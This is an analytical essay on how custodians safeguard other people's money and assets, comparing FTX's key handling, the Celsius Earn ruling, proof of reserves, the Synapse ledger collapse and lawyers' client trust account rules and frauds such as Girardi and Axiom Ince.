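Valuing all claims on a single date is reasonable when customers have to share what is left. If each claim had risen with the price of the coin, customers who held bitcoin would have taken most of the estate from those who held dollars. But a client whose coins are safe with a solvent custodian gets the coins back, including any gain in their price.

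Ray told the sentencing judge that FTX's international exchange held only 105 bitcoins when it failed, while customers were entitled to nearly 100,000. Bankman-Fried appealed partly on the grounds that FTX had been solvent, but the judges rejected that argument, White reports in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. Later investment gains helped repay customers, but the customers had never agreed to take the risk of those investments.

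### Signing keys and the limits of several signatures

A well-run exchange keeps most of its coins in cold wallets, whose signing keys are kept offline, and only enough for daily withdrawals in online "hot" wallets. According to Ray's first report, FTX kept almost all its coins in hot wallets. Its staff told some outsiders that 90 per cent were in cold storage, Unchained reported.

The keys to one wallet holding more than $100 million were in plain text on a server, according to the crypto news site The Block. Alameda's keys were in unencrypted files that many employees could open. According to TechTarget, employees with access to the group's password vault could take certain keys and move the corresponding coins on their own.

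A multi-signature wallet makes this kind of theft harder because moving coins requires signatures from a set number of keys, such as two out of three. Splitting a single key into shares, as the SEC considered for advisers, has much the same effect. FTX rarely used either method and, where it did, stored all three keys in one place, according to CoinGeek, a partisan crypto site.

On the night of the bankruptcy filing, someone stole more than $400 million of crypto from FTX. Multi-signature wallets with keys stored in different places would probably have prevented much of the theft. They would also have stopped a single dishonest employee from stealing funds.

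Multi-signature wallets, which require more than one key to approve a transfer, would have done little about Alameda. The dollars in North Dimension's bank account were controlled by a login, not signing keys. If Bankman-Fried, Wang and Singh had each held a key to FTX's coins, any two of them could have approved a transfer. All three knew about Alameda's privileges, and two had written the code for them. Kitco News' *FTX's first interim report since bankruptcy reveals massive failures in management, finance* (2023) covers the report's finding that a handful of employees had almost unlimited power over transfers.

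An independent firm holding one of the keys needed to approve withdrawals could have refused Alameda's, but only if it knew which ones to refuse. Suppose Alameda asked to withdraw 1,000 bitcoins and FTX's database showed that the withdrawal was within its limit. The request would look like any other customer's. The outside firm would need to check the ledger as well as the signature to see that Alameda's balance was negative and that the coins belonged to other people.

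Even honest signers with separate keys can be tricked into approving a theft. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion of crypto from a multi-signature cold wallet at Bybit, another exchange. They had tampered with the software that displayed transactions, so the signers saw a routine transfer while approving a transaction that gave the hackers control of the wallet. The signers all relied on the same display, when each needed an independent way to read the transaction.

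FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their assets from February 2023, two years before most other customers received anything. Japanese law requires exchanges to segregate customers' assets and keep nearly all of their crypto offline, and Ray's team found proper cold storage only in FTX's Japanese business. FTX's units in Cyprus and Singapore also segregated customers' funds, according to the bloggers Castor and Gerard.

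This is fairly good evidence for the Japanese rules, because the same people owned both exchanges. It isn't conclusive, since FTX bought the Japanese exchange only in 2022, along with its existing systems and staff. Bankman-Fried might have taken its assets too if he had had more time.

### Celsius and the transfer of title

Celsius, a crypto lender, openly took customers' coins into "Earn" accounts, which paid a return, and lent or invested them. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2022 with about 600,000 Earn accounts, which had held coins worth roughly $4.2 billion a few days earlier. Many customers thought the coins were still theirs and asked for them back.

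In January 2023, Judge Martin Glenn ruled that the coins in Celsius's Earn accounts belonged to the bankruptcy estate. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Ownership of Earn Account Assets* bases the ruling on the terms of use as a contract, which Glenn found unambiguous. In return for rewards, customers gave Celsius "all right and title" to the coins, including the right to sell, lend or pledge them without keeping an equal amount in reserve. The terms also included a warning that customers might have only a creditor's rights if Celsius went bankrupt. Celsius showed that 99.86 per cent of Earn customers had clicked to accept version six or a later version of the terms.

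The customers had some good arguments that they still owned their coins. The terms repeatedly called the arrangement a loan, and customers could ask for their coins back at any time. Several US states argued that an ordinary person wouldn't take this to mean giving up ownership. Customers also cited videos in which, they said, the chief executive, Alex Mashinsky, promised that the coins remained theirs.

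But a loan can transfer ownership, as Celsius's official creditors' committee pointed out, and an ordinary bank deposit does. The ruling also avoided favouring some Earn customers over others. Celsius didn't have enough to repay everyone, so if a few had recovered their coins in full, the rest would have received less. Glenn left individual customers free to argue that the contract didn't bind them, for example because of fraud (Morrison Foerster, 2023).

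The ruling seems right as a reading of the contract, but a clause in a long online document was a very poor way to tell 600,000 people that they were becoming unsecured lenders. By August 2025, Earn customers had recovered roughly 65 per cent of their claims, valued at July 2022 prices. Mashinsky pleaded guilty to fraud and received a 12-year sentence.

FTX's terms said that title to customers' coins "shall at all times remain with you" and that FTX could not borrow the coins. For cash, FTX promised only "electronic money" that the customer could redeem. The terms never said that FTX kept customers' cash separate, as The Block noted in its account of Ray's second report. Employees lied to the few customers who asked whether it did.

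Celsius had a second type of account, called Custody, whose terms also left title with the customer.

| | Celsius Earn | Celsius Custody | Coins at FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the coins under the terms | Celsius | The customer | The customer |
| Whether the firm could lend them out | Yes | No | No |
| What happened to them | Celsius lent or invested many of them | Celsius still had most of them | Alameda took most of them |
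| What customers got | A share of the estate | For some, their own coins in full | A dollar claim at November 2022 prices |

Some Custody customers didn't get everything back. Celsius had launched these accounts only in April 2022, and many customers had moved coins into them from Earn. US bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim certain transfers made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, so those customers could be sued, and many accepted a settlement worth 72.5 per cent. Still, the clause helped customers recover coins that Celsius had kept. FTX customers used a similar clause to argue for priority over other creditors and won some in a settlement, but the clause couldn't recover the missing coins.

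### Current rules for crypto custodians

New York's financial regulator published custody guidance for state-licensed crypto firms in January 2023, two months after FTX failed, and updated it in September 2025. A custodian must keep customers' coins separate from its own, both on the blockchain and in its books. It may pool customers' coins if its ledger records each customer's share. The custodian takes possession only for safekeeping, so it may not lend or pledge the coins, and its terms must make clear that the customer isn't merely its creditor. Under this guidance, a firm could not describe an account like Celsius's Earn as custody.

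The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation has applied to crypto custodians since 30 December 2024, though member states could give existing firms until July 2026 to get authorised. Custodians must segregate clients' coins, keep a register of each client's position, and send each client a statement at least every three months. They may not use clients' coins for their own purposes. If a custodian loses coins or keys through an incident it is responsible for, it owes the client up to the coins' market value at the time of the loss. This is weaker than an EU depositary's duty to replace lost shares. The regulation also bans an exchange from trading for itself on its own platform. FTX could have argued that this ban didn't cover Alameda because it was a separate company, so regulators have to look at who controls a trading firm.

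The US GENIUS Act of July 2025, which regulates stablecoins, takes effect by January 2027. An issuer must hold at least one dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens, in cash, short-term government debt and a few similar assets. It must publish the make-up of the reserves every month, and an accounting firm must examine the report. The issuer generally can't lend out or pledge the reserves, and if it fails, token holders come ahead of its other creditors. Firms that hold the reserves for an issuer must keep them separate from their own assets. These rules protect the token's backing, but they don't help a customer whose exchange has sold the token and kept the money.

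In the United States, SEC staff eased two custody problems in 2025. Their September letter on state trust companies applies only if the trust company segregates client crypto and does not lend or pledge it without the client's consent, and if the adviser checks the company's controls each year. The SEC's October 2026 proposal would build on that letter.

In December 2025 the SEC's staff turned to brokers, which must keep possession or control of shares that customers have fully paid for. Nobody can physically possess a digital token, so the staff said they would not object if a broker that met certain conditions treated itself as possessing a crypto security. The broker must be able to transfer the token, protect the keys, and ensure that nobody else, including the customer, can move it without the broker's authorisation. It also needs plans for a blockchain failure and for its own insolvency.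 But these are staff positions, which the SEC can withdraw far more easily than a rule. They also cover only crypto that counts as a security. Bitcoin doesn't, so customers lack this protection for what is probably their most common crypto asset.

These rules require a company that both holds coins and runs a market to keep the two activities apart internally, which FTX said it was already doing. They don't require an exchange to hand its customers' coins to a separate firm.

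### Whether proof of reserves can replace a custodian

After FTX failed, many exchanges began publishing "proof of reserves", evidence that they still held their customers' coins. FTX had shown that an exchange's own figures can be unreliable. Wang testified that the insurance fund balance on FTX's website was fake and that the software calculated it from trading volume and a random number.

A basic proof of reserves is harder to fake. The exchange lists its blockchain addresses and signs a message with the key to each one, which shows that it can move the coins there. Anyone can then look up the balances. A list showing 105 bitcoins would have revealed the shortfall to anyone who knew that FTX owed customers nearly 100,000.

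The blockchain records an exchange's coins, but its debts to customers are recorded in its own database. Proving that it has $7 billion of coins therefore doesn't show that it can repay its customers. That amount is enough if it owes them $6 billion, but far too little if it owes $15 billion.

Exchanges try to solve this with a Merkle tree, a way of combining many records into one short code that changes if any record changes. The exchange publishes the code and the total of all balances. Each customer receives enough data to check that the total includes their own balance, without seeing everyone else's.

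An exchange can still cheat by leaving customers out. If 1 per cent of customers check their balances, and the exchange omits 100 customers at random, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 500 omitted customers, it is over 99 per cent. But a cheating exchange would omit customers who hadn't logged in for years, which would make discovery much less likely.

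Negative balances are a more serious problem. If customers have $15 billion at an exchange and an affiliate has a balance of minus $8 billion, the balances total $7 billion. An exchange with $7 billion of coins would then appear to have reserves of 100 per cent, although it has less than half of what customers could withdraw. The "Korean friend" account could have had this effect. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described the trick shortly after FTX failed. He also described a remedy that some exchanges now use, a cryptographic proof that no balance is below zero.

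Even the better proofs leave out debts to anyone other than customers. An exchange might have borrowed $2 billion of the coins the day before the proof and have to return them the day after. It might also have pledged coins to a lender who can seize them, or owe a large tax bill. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, warned investors in March 2023 that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits and may not cover what an exchange owes. The proofs also leave out cash, such as the money in fiat@ftx.com, because a bank balance has no public address.

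So proof of reserves is useful as a form of reconciliation. If it is done often and covers liabilities properly, it is probably better than an annual audit at exposing missing coins. But the exchange still controls the coins. It can prove that it has them at noon and send them to an affiliate a minute later, a transfer that an independent custodian can refuse.

Some custodians now let clients trade on an exchange while the coins stay with the custodian, so exchanges no longer have a strong argument that sending every trade through an outside custodian would be too slow for large traders. A fund might keep $10 million of coins with a custodian and lose $200,000 on the exchange during the day, in which case the custodian sends the exchange only the $200,000. If the exchange fails, the fund risks the day's unsettled gains and any coins it had already moved to the exchange, instead of the whole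 $10 million. The custodian has to check the exchange's figures before paying, and the service costs money, so people with a few hundred dollars of crypto mostly still leave it with the exchange.

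## Synapse: pooled deposits without a reliable record of owners

Synapse Financial Technologies, a Californian software company, kept a ledger of who owned customers' deposits, while independent banks held the money. FTX had held its customers' coins as well as keeping the ledger. Despite this separation, users of many savings and payment apps lost access to their deposits when Synapse went bankrupt in April 2024, because nobody could reliably work out which money belonged to whom.

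### Apps, a ledger and four banks

Companies such as Yotta and Juno offered accounts through phone apps but were not banks. Synapse connected about 100 of these companies to four banks: Evolve, Lineage, AMG and American Bank. If a user paid $500 into an app, the cash usually went into a pooled account at one of the banks. The industry calls this an FBO account because the bank holds it "for the benefit of" the app's users.

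| Party | What it did | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| App | Dealt with users | Its own users' balances |
| Synapse | Kept the ledger and told banks where to send money | Every user's balance, and the bank supposed to hold it |
| Bank | Held the money and made payments | The total in each pooled account |

The banks later told Jelena McWilliams, Synapse's bankruptcy trustee, that they had not known whose money was in any particular pooled account.

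Synapse freely used its authority to direct the money. McWilliams (2024) explains in *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* that an app's users might deposit into an account at one bank and withdraw from an account at another. Over several months, Synapse's brokerage subsidiary moved about $650 million from Evolve to AMG and other banks. Lineage said it discovered in autumn 2023 that Synapse had transferred about $60 million of users' money into a reserve account securing Synapse's own obligations. Lineage moved the money into a pooled account for users and ended the relationship in March 2024. A bank could catch a transfer like this one because users' money plainly didn't belong in a reserve account, but it had no similar way to check a transfer between two pooled accounts.

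### The freeze and the missing money

Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and tried to sell its business for $9.7 million. The sale collapsed in May over a disputed settlement with Evolve. Evolve then told the court that it had lost access to Synapse's computer systems and had to freeze users' accounts. By 24 May, when McWilliams took over, Synapse had run out of money and dismissed all its staff, including the engineers who understood the ledger.

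In June, McWilliams wrote to regulators that the bankruptcy had stranded "tens of thousands" of users. EMEA Tribune's *Synapse bankruptcy trustee says $85 million of customer savings is missing* puts the number at more than 100,000. The higher figure looks more likely, because by the end of November 2024 AMG had paid about 91,400 users and Lineage had paid about 10,100. Some people may have had money at both, however.

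The banks reported holding about $219 million in pooled accounts in May 2024. That figure seems to include about $55 million that AMG paid out just before McWilliams's appointment. On 6 June, the banks had about $180 million left, while users' balances in the ledgers totaled $265 million, a shortfall of $85 million.

Two weeks later, McWilliams's *Chapter 11 Trustee's Third Status Report* (2024) gave a range of $65 million to $96 million. The banks also had about $31 million from interest and rebates, and nobody had established how much of it belonged to users.

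### Why the records disagreed

Lineage and Evolve each attached an explanation to that report. Lineage pointed out that Synapse spread a single user's money across several banks, so someone might have $50 at one bank, $100 at a second and a $50 overdraft at a third. This user should get $100 in total, but the first two banks would pay out $150 if each looked only at its own balance.

Synapse also moved hundreds of millions of dollars between banks in lump sums, without recording whose money was in each transfer. In its final ledger, it then assigned millions of dollars of missing money to particular banks, "apparently on an arbitrary basis", according to Lineage.

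Evolve found a larger discrepancy in the records for Yotta. On 11 April, Synapse's ledger showed $109 million of Yotta users' money at American Bank, AMG and six other banks. On 17 May, it showed $1.4 million at AMG and nothing at the others. Evolve said it had not received the money and that none of those banks had paid it to Yotta's users. Either about $108 million had gone somewhere else or the ledger recorded transfers that never happened.

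The banks' own cash records seem to have been in better order. Lineage matched its balance to the Federal Reserve's records, and AMG reported that outside accountants had found no irregularities in its Synapse accounts. But these checks only confirmed how much money each bank had.

By December 2024 the banks were openly disagreeing about the cause. McWilliams's *Chapter 11 Trustee's Thirteenth Status Report* (2024) includes AMG's complaint that Evolve had reconciled transactions only from 30 September 2023, although it had worked with Synapse since 2017. AMG has an interest in blaming Evolve, but its objection is a good one, because a reconciliation that starts partway through can't show whether money was already missing. Evolve replied that it had offered to share its transaction data and was seeking the other banks' data.

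### Two banks, three users and $10 missing

Suppose Synapse's ledger shows that Dana is owed $50, Eli $30 and Fay $20, for a total of $100. Bank A holds $60 and Bank B holds $30, so $10 is missing. Each bank's cash matches its own record of payments in and out.

The banks find two versions of the ledger. Both put Dana's money at Bank A and Eli's at Bank B, but the April version puts Fay's at Bank B and the May version puts it at Bank A. The table shows what happens if each bank pays only the users assigned to it, and what happens if the banks combine their cash.

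| User | Balance | April version | May version | Banks combine cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $50 | $50 | $43 | $45 |
| Eli | $30 | $18 | $30 | $27 |
| Fay | $20 | $12 | $17 | $18 |
| Left at Bank A | | $10 | $0 | $0 |

Bank A doesn't know whether it should pay Fay at all. If it pays Dana $50 and the May version is right, it will have only $10 left for Fay. If it waits, Dana can't pay her rent. Bank B has the same problem with Fay, and each bank can argue that the missing $10 is the other's responsibility.

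Combining the cash looks fairest, since none of the three users chose a bank. But both banks must agree to it or a court must order it, and everyone must still trust the ledger's individual balances. Evolve proposed something similar in June 2024, with the trustee or the court deciding who got what. AMG wanted to pay the users on its own list in full, because the apps had confirmed nearly all of those balances. Lineage wanted to send its money to the firms it thought had the direct relationship with Synapse's brokerage subsidiary.

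Separate custody helped the users somewhat. Most of the money was still in the banks when Synapse collapsed, and Synapse's lenders did not take it. But an independent holder can return assets only if it, or someone else independent, can identify the owners. The apps had records of their users' balances, but nobody independent of Synapse had a complete record linking those balances to the money at each bank.

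### What users got back

By 2 December 2024 the banks had paid out, or were paying out, 87 per cent of the money in the pooled accounts.

| Bank | Held in May 2024 | Paid or being paid by 2 December |
|---|---|---|
| AMG | $110.3 million | $109.9 million |
| Lineage | $61.8 million | $56.9 million |
| Evolve | $46.9 million | $24.6 million |
| American Bank | $0.04 million | $0 |
| Total | $219.1 million | $191.4 million |

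The 87 per cent is a share of the money the banks had, so it leaves out the missing money. On the June figures, $180 million in cash would have covered only 68 cents of each dollar still owed to users. Including the $55 million that AMG had already paid, the figure rises to about 73 cents. Lineage complained that this early payment, mostly to one app's users, made a fair division harder.

How much users recovered depended heavily on which bank Synapse's ledger had assigned them to. By AMG's account, the final ledger assigned it balances of $110,290,040.10, exactly the amount of cash it had. AMG had received $87.6 million of that cash from other banks between 8 and 17 May. It paid more than 85,000 users of 12 apps in full, but Evolve told some users that it would pay them much less than the ledger showed. AMG's report quotes a Yotta user with a balance of $204.93 whose payment from Evolve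 was $0.

This doesn't suggest that AMG did anything wrong, since it checked its list with the apps before paying. But it shows that because Synapse kept the ledger, it could largely determine who bore the shortfall by assigning users to one bank or another, even though it held none of the money.

McWilliams never had enough money to trace the shortfall. One forensic firm estimated a fee far beyond what the estate could pay. McWilliams's *Chapter 11 Trustee's Fifteenth Status Report* (2025) says that she offered Synapse's data to regulators and private firms, but all declined to take it on because of the expense and complexity. Lineage had by then paid out 95 per cent of the money it held, while Evolve declined to disclose its total. McWilliams's *Chapter 11 Trustee's Sixteenth Status Report* (2025) says that she had wound down the reconciliation by April 2025, and that many users were still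 waiting for the rest of their balances. In June she asked the court to dismiss the case or convert it to a liquidation, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, then found another source of money for Synapse's victims. In August 2025 it accused Synapse of failing to keep adequate records of where users' money was and to ensure they matched the banks' records. The court entered an agreed judgment in September. CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* explains that the penalty was only $1, but that any penalty lets the agency compensate victims from its civil penalty fund. That fund contains penalties paid by other companies. The agency later allocated $46,248,291 to Synapse's victims, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*, which said it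 was unclear how they would share it. The allocation would cover roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the estimated shortfall.

Regulators have also acted against two of the banks, though not over Synapse's missing money. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to improve its risk management and its controls against money laundering, and said the action was independent of the bankruptcy. PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lineage, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, agreed to a consent order that mainly concerns capital, earnings, problem loans and reliance on deposits from brokers.

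### Why deposit insurance did not pay

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks, generally up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and pays when an insured bank fails. Synapse was not a bank, and all four of its partner banks stayed open, so the insurance never applied.

Deposit insurance would have helped only partly even if a bank had failed. Insurance on a pooled account can "pass through" to individual users, but only if records show how much belongs to each of them. Mondaq's *FDIC Proposes New Requirements for Custodial Accounts* notes that the existing rules require such records but don't require the bank to keep them. If Bank A in the example had failed, the FDIC would have needed Synapse's ledger to find out who owned the $60. The insurance would not have covered the missing $10, because that money was not in the bank.

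Synapse's subsidiary had spread users' money across more banks, partly to increase the users' insurance coverage. That could help someone with $1 million, which is more than the insurance limit at a single bank. A user with $5,000 gained no extra coverage, and their money became harder to trace.

### The proposal for daily records

In September 2024, the FDIC responded with a proposed rule, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts*. It would apply to pooled accounts from which users can direct payments to other people. For such an account to qualify for pass-through insurance, the bank would have to keep a record of each beneficial owner, that owner's balance and the legal category of ownership. Compliance Alliance's *Have You Heard of the New Proposed Recordkeeping Requirements for Custodial Accounts?* lists lawyers' pooled accounts and escrow accounts among the exemptions.

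A bank could let another company keep the records if the bank had direct, continuous and unrestricted access to them. Whoever kept the records, the bank would have to reconcile the account with the owners' balances at least daily. A senior executive would also have to certify compliance every year (KPMG, 2024).

Continuous access would address the problem Evolve reported in May 2024, but keeping a copy at the bank seems safer. After Synapse stopped paying its bills, McWilliams had to ask the companies hosting its data not to shut it off. Two engineers who supposedly had the master credentials for one system told her they had no access.

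In the example, the rule would quickly expose the May version of the ledger, which assigns $70 of balances to a bank holding $60. But a dishonest ledger keeper could send the banks lists that add up to $90 while the apps still show users $100. Proof of reserves has a similar weakness when an exchange leaves out some of its customers. One remedy would be to let users look up their balances directly at the bank.

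Banks objected to the cost. A bank serving dozens of apps would have to receive, check and store a file from each of them every day, and some small banks might stop serving apps. Users would probably pay for part of this through higher fees or lower interest. Still, checking one day's payments is much easier than reconstructing years of them. Lineage had to compare millions of transactions after Synapse failed, and the banks still couldn't explain the shortfall. So the cost seems justified for everyday spending accounts, perhaps with simpler requirements for small programmes.

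In November 2024, the FDIC extended the comment period on the proposed rule (FDIC, *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts; Extension of Comment Period*, 2024). It does not appear to have adopted the rule since.

On 17 November 2026 the FDIC's board unanimously approved a different proposal, on custodial deposits (EconoTimes, *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice*, 2026). The proposal carries out part of a new housing law. PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026) says it has implications for banks that pay technology companies to run deposit programmes for trusts and retirement plans. Williams's *How the housing bill quietly helps out fintech, crypto* (2026) reported that these companies may benefit most from the law's provision on custodial deposits. If the new rule encourages more of these arrangements, the FDIC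 should first settle who must keep the ownership records.

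## Lawyers' client trust accounts

Lawyers often hold money for their clients, such as a house buyer's deposit, a legal settlement or fees paid in advance. A bank holds the money in a pooled account, but the lawyer decides when it leaves and keeps the ledger of each client's share. Synapse had similar powers over its users' deposits. Unlike Synapse, lawyers work under detailed rules about the account, and outsiders have several ways to check whether they follow them.

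### Model Rule 1.15

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that states adapt and enforce. Under Model Rule 1.15, which covers clients' property, lawyers must keep clients' money in a separate account from their own and preserve complete records for five years after the work ends, according to Quimbee's *Model Rule of Professional Conduct 1.15*. Arizona lawyers may put their own money into the account only to cover bank charges and card fees, according to the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.15 Safekeeping Property*.

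Fees that a client pays in advance also go into the trust account, and the lawyer may take them out only after earning them. Suppose a client pays $6,000 to a lawyer who charges $300 an hour. After eight hours of work the lawyer may withdraw $2,400. The other $3,600 still belongs to the client, who can dismiss the lawyer and get it back.

When settlement money arrives, the lawyer must promptly tell everyone with an interest in it, who may include a hospital the client owes as well as the client. The lawyer must then promptly pay each of them their share, and account for the money if they ask.

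If people disagree about who owns part of the money, only that part stays in the account. Suppose a case settles for $90,000. The lawyer claims a $30,000 fee, but the client thinks it should be $25,000. The client gets $60,000 immediately and the lawyer gets $25,000, leaving $5,000 in dispute. An opinion in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.15 General Duties Regarding Safekeeping Property* requires the lawyer either to hold the disputed money until the parties resolve the dispute or to ask a court to decide who gets it.

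The D.C. Bar tells lawyers to keep records that would resolve any question about who owns the money without help from the lawyer or the client. Synapse's ledger did not meet that standard once its staff had left.

### Who gets the interest

Most clients' balances in a trust account are too small, or stay there too briefly, to earn the client any interest after costs. At 2 per cent, $2,000 earns about $3.29 in 30 days, which is less than it costs to run a separate account. But a pooled account with an average balance of $200,000 earns $4,000 a year at the same rate. Every US state has a programme, usually called Interest on Lawyers' Trust Accounts (IOLTA), under which banks send this interest to a fund that pays mainly for civil legal aid. If a client's money is enough to earn interest after costs, the lawyer should put it in a separate account, and the client gets the interest.

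Some clients argued that IOLTA took their property. The US Supreme Court agreed in 1998 that the interest belonged to them. But in 2003 it ruled 5–4 that the state owed them no compensation, because they couldn't have earned any interest after costs without IOLTA.

In England and Wales, law firms may keep part of the interest on client money if they pay clients a "fair sum". The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)'s *Response to Ministry of Justice consultation* calls this difficult to justify, because it could encourage firms to hold money for longer than necessary. The government plans to take most of the interest to help fund the justice system. *Small firms, sole practitioners and conveyancers heap pressure on SRA* (Rose, 2026) reports that small firms are petitioning for a review of that plan and other reforms. Some small firms depend on the interest to stay in business, which is a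 reason to worry about letting them hold client money.

### Three-way reconciliation

Lawyers check a trust account by comparing three figures. The first is the bank's balance, adjusted for payments still in transit. The second is the balance in the account book, which lists every payment in and out. The third is the sum of the client ledgers, which show how much the lawyer holds for each client. Many US states require this comparison every month or quarter, and English firms must do it at least every five weeks.

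Suppose a lawyer has three clients, Gita, Hugo and Iris.

| | 31 March | 30 April |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | $83,000 | $75,000 |
| Payments the bank hasn't yet made | −$10,000 | $0 |
| Deposits the bank hasn't yet credited | +$2,000 | $0 |
| **Adjusted bank balance** | **$75,000** | **$75,000** |
| **Account book** | **$75,000** | **$75,000** |
| Gita's ledger | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Hugo's ledger | $30,000 | $40,000 |
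| Iris's ledger | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| **Sum of ledgers** | **$75,000** | **$75,000** |

A mismatch helps locate an error. If the adjusted bank balance were $74,000 and the account book showed $75,000, the lawyer might have forgotten to record a $1,000 payment. If the account book showed $75,000 and the ledgers added up to $77,000, the lawyer might have entered a $2,000 payment in the book without deducting it from any client's ledger.

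In the table, all three totals match in both months, but by the end of April the account is short. During April, Hugo paid in another $10,000, and the lawyer paid an expert $10,000 on Iris's behalf, although Iris had only $5,000. The lawyer now owes Gita and Hugo $80,000 but has only $75,000, because $5,000 of their money went to Iris's expert. The totals still match because they include Iris's negative balance. Crypto exchanges can also use negative balances to hide a shortfall in a proof of reserves.

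The remedy is to check each client's ledger as well as the account's total. English rules try to prevent the problem earlier by letting a firm withdraw money for a client only if it holds enough for that client, according to LexisNexis' *Client account withdrawals*. The payment to Iris's expert would therefore have broken the rules even with $75,000 in the account.

Checking for negative ledgers doesn't catch a lawyer who makes false entries, because the lawyer writes both the account book and the ledgers. Suppose the lawyer takes $15,000 of Gita's money and records it as a fee for work that never happened. The bank balance, the account book and the total of the ledgers all fall to $60,000, and Gita's ledger is still positive. Gita is probably the only person who could spot the theft, and only if she sees an honest record of her account.

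### Overdraft reports, audits and compensation

In most US states, lawyers may keep trust accounts only at banks that have agreed to report overdrafts to the disciplinary authority. The bank must report an overdraft even if it covers the payment. This reporting costs little, and it comes from someone other than the lawyer. But the bank sees only the account's total balance, so the lawyer in the example could spend all $75,000 before the bank had anything to report.

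Some states, including New York, also require insurers to notify the client when they pay a settlement to the client's lawyer. This guards against a theft that reconciliation would not reveal, in which the lawyer never tells the client that the money has arrived.

A minority of states audit trust accounts at random, much as accountants carry out surprise examinations of investment advisers. New Jersey has done this since 1981 and has found serious dishonesty in under 2 per cent of audits. This suggests that most lawyers are honest, though it doesn't show how many would have stolen without the threat of an audit. In *In re Wade* (2022), the New Jersey Supreme Court disbarred a lawyer who had used clients' money to keep her practice going and then repaid it. A random audit had found the withdrawals, which her clients had little reason to complain about because they had lost nothing.

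Disbarring a lawyer who steals client money doesn't repay the client, so every US state has a client protection fund, usually financed by lawyers' annual fees, to compensate victims. New York's fund has paid more than $200 million since 1982. It pays up to $400,000 per loss, while California's pays up to $100,000 for recent losses. These limits cover many claims, but a client whose lawyer steals a large injury settlement may get back only a small part of it.

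England's compensation fund works in a similar way, and the profession also funds it. Rose (2026), in *Veteran solicitor let hand-written accounts fall into chaos*, reports that the fund paid £400,000 to the former clients of one solicitor who had failed to keep his hand-written accounts in order. He was suspended for nine months. Honest lawyers pay for the failures of others, so the profession has a financial reason to want better checks.

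### Tom Girardi

Tom Girardi was one of the best-known trial lawyers in California and had worked on the water pollution case behind the film *Erin Brockovich*. His firm, Girardi Keese, received settlement money for injured people and bereaved families, then spent much of it on other things.

He stole partly by lying to clients about their settlements. According to federal prosecutors, he negotiated a $53 million settlement for a man severely burned in a gas explosion and told him it was $7.25 million. He told other clients that he couldn't pay them yet because of tax problems or because a judge still had to approve the payment. When a client became too insistent, the firm could send some money from another client's settlement. As long as new settlements kept arriving, the trust account's balance could stay above zero.

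The scheme collapsed in December 2020, when a law firm that had worked with Girardi told a federal court in Chicago that he had not passed on settlement money to families of people killed in the 2018 Lion Air crash. The judge found that at least $2 million was missing and froze Girardi's assets. Creditors then forced him and his firm into bankruptcy. A jury convicted him of four counts of wire fraud in August 2024, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison.

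Clients had complained about Girardi for decades. In November 2022 the State Bar of California, which disciplines the state's lawyers, disclosed that it had opened 205 complaint files on him over 40 years. It did not publicly discipline him until after his firm collapsed. An investigation commissioned by the State Bar found that he had cultivated relationships with its staff and officials, partly through gifts and meals. The State Bar had the information it needed in its own files but didn't act, partly because the people who should have checked Girardi were too close to him.

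California responded with the Client Trust Account Protection Program, which began in 2023. Lawyers must register their trust accounts every year, complete a self-assessment and certify that they understand and follow the rules. California also specified what "promptly" means. A lawyer normally has 14 days to tell a client that money has arrived, and must be able to justify taking more than 45 days to pay out undisputed money. Another new rule requires lawyers to report a colleague if they have good evidence that the colleague is stealing from clients.

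Registration gives the State Bar a list of accounts to inspect, and self-assessment should help careless lawyers who don't know the rules. Neither would have done much to stop Girardi, who would presumably have signed the forms. The deadlines seem more useful against someone like him, because a client who has waited 60 days can point to a specific breach. But they depend on the client knowing that the money has arrived and on the State Bar taking the complaint seriously. Inspections of lawyers' bank records, which the State Bar planned as a later stage of the programme, would depend less on either.

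### Axiom Ince and the missing bank letter

Axiom Ince was an English law firm that grew quickly by taking over other firms, including Ince and Plexus, which were struggling. One person was its owner, manager and compliance officer. When the firm closed in October 2023, about £60 million of client money was missing and about 1,400 people lost their jobs, according to the Legal Services Board's *Enforcement action begun against SRA following Axiom Ince review*. The Board oversees the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and other legal regulators. The criminal case continues, and in October 2026 the firm's former finance chief denied a new charge, according to Law360's *Axiom Ince's Ex-CFO Denies Destroying Docs In SFO Probe*.

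The SRA had sent investigators to the firm in October 2022, a year before it closed, because the firm had reported a former employee. According to Legal Futures' *Axiom Ince report*, the SRA's policy was to check client accounts on such visits, whatever the reason for them. But the investigators did not compare the firm's figures with its bank statements, copy the statements or ask the bank for a letter confirming the balances. Carson McDowell, a Northern Irish law firm that reviewed the case for the LSB, concluded that the SRA had missed an opportunity to detect the alleged theft. The SRA also knew that the firm had been buying other firms rapidly since September 2020, but did not assess the risk until March 2023.

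The SRA accepted that it could have done more, but said it was "unrealistic to expect regulation to prevent all harms" (quoted in Howden's *Axiom Ince Report*). That is true in general, but it is a poor defence here because asking the bank was a basic step.

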